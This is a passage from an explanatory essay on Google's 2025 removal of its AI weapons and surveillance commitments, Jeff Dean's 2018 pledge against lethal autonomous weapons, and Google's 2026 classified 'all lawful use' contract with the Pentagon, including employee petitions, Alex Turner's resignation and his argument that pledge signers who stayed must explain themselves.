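This is a reasonable case for working with democratic governments on security. If the other side's armies will have good AI whatever Google does, Google's refusal may only weaken the governments it prefers. Gregory Allen had argued something similar in 2018.

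That argument does not fully justify deleting the weapons clause, however, because Google's 2018 principles already allowed a great deal of national-security work. The examples Hassabis gave Axios were defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks, which the clause would not have prevented Google from building. To justify removing it, he needed to show that democracies also required Google's help with weapons that injure people, and neither he nor Manyika made that argument in public. Their post did not mention the deleted promises. When AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred its reporters to the post, according to Fortune (2025). Another spokesperson declined to answer The Washington Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

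Critics suspected a more immediate motive. Fortune noted that the revision came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington research and advocacy group, linked it to Trump's decision to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. The timing gives some support to the suspicion but does not prove it, and Google had commercial reasons to want defence work under any president.

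EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) objected mainly that Google had broken a promise and replaced it with "imprecise commitments" just when the world needed more safeguards. It argued that military AI was already doing significant harm, including in the bombing of civilians. Human Rights Watch, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, said more specifically that armies often rely on "incomplete or faulty data" and that AI makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for what happens on the battlefield. Lucy Suchman and the other academics had said much the same about Maven seven years earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, also criticised the reversal.

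These criticisms do not fully answer Hassabis and Manyika, because the harms that EPIC and Human Rights Watch describe might be worse if undemocratic states had the better technology. But even if Hassabis and Manyika are right, Google gave something up. The point of a public promise about weapons is that other people can rely on it when keeping it becomes inconvenient, and competition with China and pressure from Washington were both foreseeable in 2018.

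### Hassabis's claim that nothing had changed

Hassabis told Axios that despite the revision, "our values and our intent has not changed," and that he was comfortable with the committees and senior people who would think through the trade-offs. He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them. In another interview he went further, saying "nothing's changed about our principles".

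Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, objected to that last remark. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he pointed out that Hassabis had himself announced the removal of the prohibitions, and concluded that the two statements could not both be true. He raised this in an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed.

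Turner is right if "principles" means the published rules. Hassabis's claim makes more sense as a statement about values, since a person can keep the same values while deciding that a fixed rule no longer serves them. But outsiders could not check Google's values, whereas they could compare a contract with the weapons clause.

Hassabis's history makes the remark harder to accept. He said in 2015 that the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google the year before included a promise that nobody would use its technology for military or surveillance purposes. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that by April 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. TechSpot reported that in January 2026 a DeepMind vice president told staff the company was "leaning more" into national-security work, and that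 Hassabis again said he was comfortable with its position.

Dean was Google's chief scientist by the time of the revision. He did not co-write the February 2025 post, and no public comment from him on the change at the time is known. He and Hassabis had both signed the 2018 pledge as individuals, and that pledge ruled out work that Google's principles no longer prohibited.

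## Dean and Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon

The difference between Dean's pledge and Google's rules began to matter in February 2026. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use", a contract term that lets the government use an AI model for any lawful purpose, with no further limits from the company. It wanted Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Dean was Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project.

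### The Pentagon's demand

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with major AI laboratories, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), the Pentagon then pushed companies to offer their tools on classified networks without the restrictions they normally apply. These networks are used for sensitive work such as mission planning and weapons targeting.

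Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not allow the military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company until 27 February to drop these restrictions. He said he would otherwise cancel its contracts and label it a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies.

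The Pentagon denied that it wanted either of the uses Anthropic feared. A senior official told CNN that legality was "the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user", and Platformer reported that Hegseth compared Anthropic's position to telling the military it could not fly a certain aircraft on a certain mission. The comparison has some force, because aircraft makers don't choose missions and a government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for what its military does.

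But the law restricts these uses only loosely. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say that American agencies may buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which amounts to mass surveillance. There is no treaty against lethal autonomous weapons either, so a use could be lawful and still be one that Dean had promised not to support. If the Pentagon did not want these two uses, it would have given up little by excluding them, apart from the principle that suppliers do not set its terms.

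Anthropic refused, and the government carried out its threat. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement, which it said protected the same two red lines.

### Dean's posts, the petition and the court brief

On 25 February, hours after Hegseth set the deadline, Dean had already publicly backed a comment by the Harvard professor Boaz Barak. Barak had written that the last thing he wanted was for the government to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* (2026) reproduces Dean's post, in which he wrote that such surveillance breaches the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and has "a chilling effect on freedom of expression".

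Dean shared the 2018 pledge again in another post. Telecomlive's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed* observed that the two posts together matched Anthropic's two red lines. Dean said his position had not changed since he signed the pledge, according to AIDIRECTORY's *Google DeepMind scientist backs Anthropic limits in Pentagon dispute* (2026), a summary of a Wired report. In 2018 he had spoken about autonomous weapons in general, but this time he repeated his pledge while Google was negotiating with the Pentagon. None of these reports has him saying what Google should do.

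The next day Google employees wrote to Dean and asked him to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed their red lines. These were no surveillance of American citizens with Gemini and no autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported more than 100 signatures. Alex Turner, who organised the petition, says that about 250 people signed within a day or two, so the reporters probably had an early count. He later regretted asking to protect only Americans from surveillance.

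The 2018 protesters had relied on numbers, but Turner deliberately chose one person, Dean. He explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he thought Google would not care if a hundred research engineers quit, whereas losing Dean could leave the Gemini project "in shambles". He also reasoned that Pichai could break up a large group by offering some of its members money to stay, which would not work with a single person.

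On 9 March Anthropic challenged its designation in court. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a supporting amicus brief (a written argument from people who are not parties to the case). *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing a leading American AI company would harm US competitiveness. Turner says they also told the court that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. He says he was responsible for 8 of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind, including Dean's. Microsoft also filed in the case, but Google did not.

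This was the boldest thing Dean is known to have done in the dispute, and Turner credits him for speaking out while Google's other executives stayed silent. It left open the main question of whether Google had a duty to refuse the Pentagon's terms, because someone can believe that Anthropic had a right to refuse them without believing that Google was obliged to.

The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the 2018 protests. A former official told the paper that the Google signatures on the brief had added to these concerns, and that some in the administration feared Google would agree to broad use and then back out again. Turner believes this slowed the negotiations. Any delay was short, because Google signed seven weeks after the brief.

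Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and brought a 25-page proposal for a better contract. The proposal would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. Google's chief scientist would have appointed a seven-member review body, with two seats for Google Cloud. The body could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Executives could have overruled it, but Google would have had to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report.

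Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not said what else they discussed. Two weeks later he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. The two referred Turner to junior colleagues and never gave him an assessment.

### The contract of 27 April

Google signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company described the deal as an amendment to its existing contract with the Pentagon. Turner found out at 11:45 that night from a group chat. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site, which Reuters summarised:

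- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, or for mass surveillance inside the United States, unless people have appropriate oversight and control.
- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

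Experts told Nolan that the "should not" clause puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Even a binding version would have depended on what counts as "appropriate" oversight. The duty to adjust filters may matter more, because it affects the product itself. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, said Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that stopped the government from doing something lawful. But OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock thought Google's terms looked more permissive than OpenAI's, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that the rest might weaken its assurances.

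Google's spokespeople said that the company still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". They called it "a responsible approach" to give the Pentagon access to Google's commercial models on standard industry terms through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker defended the contract to staff the next day. A DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that the closest management had come to answering was a memo on responsible AI and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the deal.

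API access would be more reassuring if Google could monitor its use. Many classified networks have no outside connection, and The Next Web points out that on such a network Google cannot see the military's questions, the model's answers or the decisions that follow. Google has not publicly explained how the classified service works, but its statement mentioned access "including on Google infrastructure", so some of the work may run on its own machines. Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's own network, in which case Google's staff would have nothing to monitor.

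Before the deal was signed, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject classified work. The total later reached about a thousand, a quarter of the number who had signed against Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining position. She added that Google had learned from 2018 and closed many of the internal mailing lists people had used to organise.

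### Turner's argument about the pledge

Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June and published his case against the signers who stayed on 15 July. It applies to Dean, Hassabis and several others, and has four steps:

1. The 2018 pledge forbids its signers to support lethal autonomous weapons.
2. Google has given up the power to stop the Pentagon from using Gemini for such weapons.
3. Someone who stays at Google and builds Gemini is therefore supporting them.
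4. So a signer must explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, renounce the pledge and say why, or quit.

Turner is a party to this dispute. He organised the petition, recruited Dean for the brief, wrote the proposal that Google's managers ignored and resigned over the contract. His essay is also the main source for much of what happened inside the company. But readers can check the argument itself against the pledge and the reported terms.

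Nobody disputes that Dean made the promise, and he had repeated it in February. The claim that Google gave up its power to prevent the use is also well supported, since the company has no veto and must adjust its filters on request. Google could still decline to renew the contract, as it did with Maven. But Maven's purpose was widely known in 2018, whereas Google might never learn of a classified use that would give it a reason not to renew.

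Turner adds that the Pentagon wants these weapons, noting that in 2026 it requested more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps. The Pentagon says it has no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. Both statements may be true, because a budget for autonomous weapons presumably pays for many systems that leave the choice of human targets to a person.

The argument is weakest in the step from building Gemini to supporting the weapons. A defender of Dean could say that permitting a use is different from supporting it. An engineer who works on Gmail does not support a drone strike just because an officer ordered it by email. Dean had used Gmail in 2018 as his example of an acceptable service. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan was critical of the deal but said models like Gemini were still too slow and large to run on something like a drone. He was more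 worried about the precedent for later systems.

Turner replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", and Gemini differs from Gmail in ways that support his argument. A model that can interpret images and suggest targets could perform some of a weapon's functions, and one that writes software could help engineers build the weapon. Google has also agreed to change the product's safeguards for the Pentagon, which goes further than supplying the standard version. Still, nobody has shown that the Pentagon has used Gemini for a lethal autonomous weapon. The contract does not prove that Dean broke his pledge, but it does mean that neither he nor anyone else at Google could be sure he was keeping it.

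Another defence is that people like Dean do more good inside the company. Turner objects that employees with ethical concerns did not win a single binding term. This is a serious objection to relying on influence in general, but it doesn't show that influence never works. Google reportedly stopped bidding for a military drone contract after an ethics review, and Turner concedes that the review sometimes has a real effect. But he argues that reviewers can only reject a purpose they can see, and that "all lawful use" doesn't specify one. This seems right for classified work, and it would leave insiders with some influence over contracts that name a weapon but very little over this one.

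Other companies would also have supplied the Pentagon. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already accepted similar terms, and on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway and that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal. He thinks a second refusal, from a company of Google's size, would have encouraged the rest of the industry to resist, though nobody can test that now. But the other suppliers matter only to whether refusing would have done any good. Dean had promised not to support these weapons himself, and he had not made that promise conditional on what others did.

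Turner's conclusion is milder than his tone suggests, because he accepts that a signer can stay if he explains himself. The pledge does not require even an explanation. But a promise like this is useful only if other people can tell whether the signer is keeping it, and Dean had drawn attention to his own two months before Google signed the contract. He could easily have explained how he interpreted the word "support" without disclosing anything classified.

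Turner is also "comfortable guessing" that Dean never threatened to resign, because he would expect such a threat to have produced at least some binding terms. This inference is shaky because, by Turner's own account, the Pentagon would have refused such terms. Google may therefore have had to choose between signing and walking away, and Pichai could have signed despite a threat. Turner can say with confidence that Dean did not leave when Google signed.

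### Resignations and Dean's departure

A few others did leave over the contract. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, resigned in June and said that management had lost its moral compass (Collins 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had resigned, and the BBC spoke to several more DeepMind staff who had quit or were leaving.

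Dean left Google on 5 August 2026 to found Discovery Loop, with Alphabet as an investor. Turner added a note to *Why I left Google DeepMind* the same day. He wrote that Pichai had tried to keep Dean, and that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving. He acknowledged that no public information connected the departure with the Pentagon contract.

Dean's motive for leaving does not affect Turner's test, because a signer who has left is no longer building Gemini for Google. It does matter for understanding what Dean thought of the contract. He stayed for more than three months after Google signed it, and Alphabet's investment suggests that they parted on good terms. The contract may still have been a factor, but he has made no known public statement about it, or about military AI since he left.
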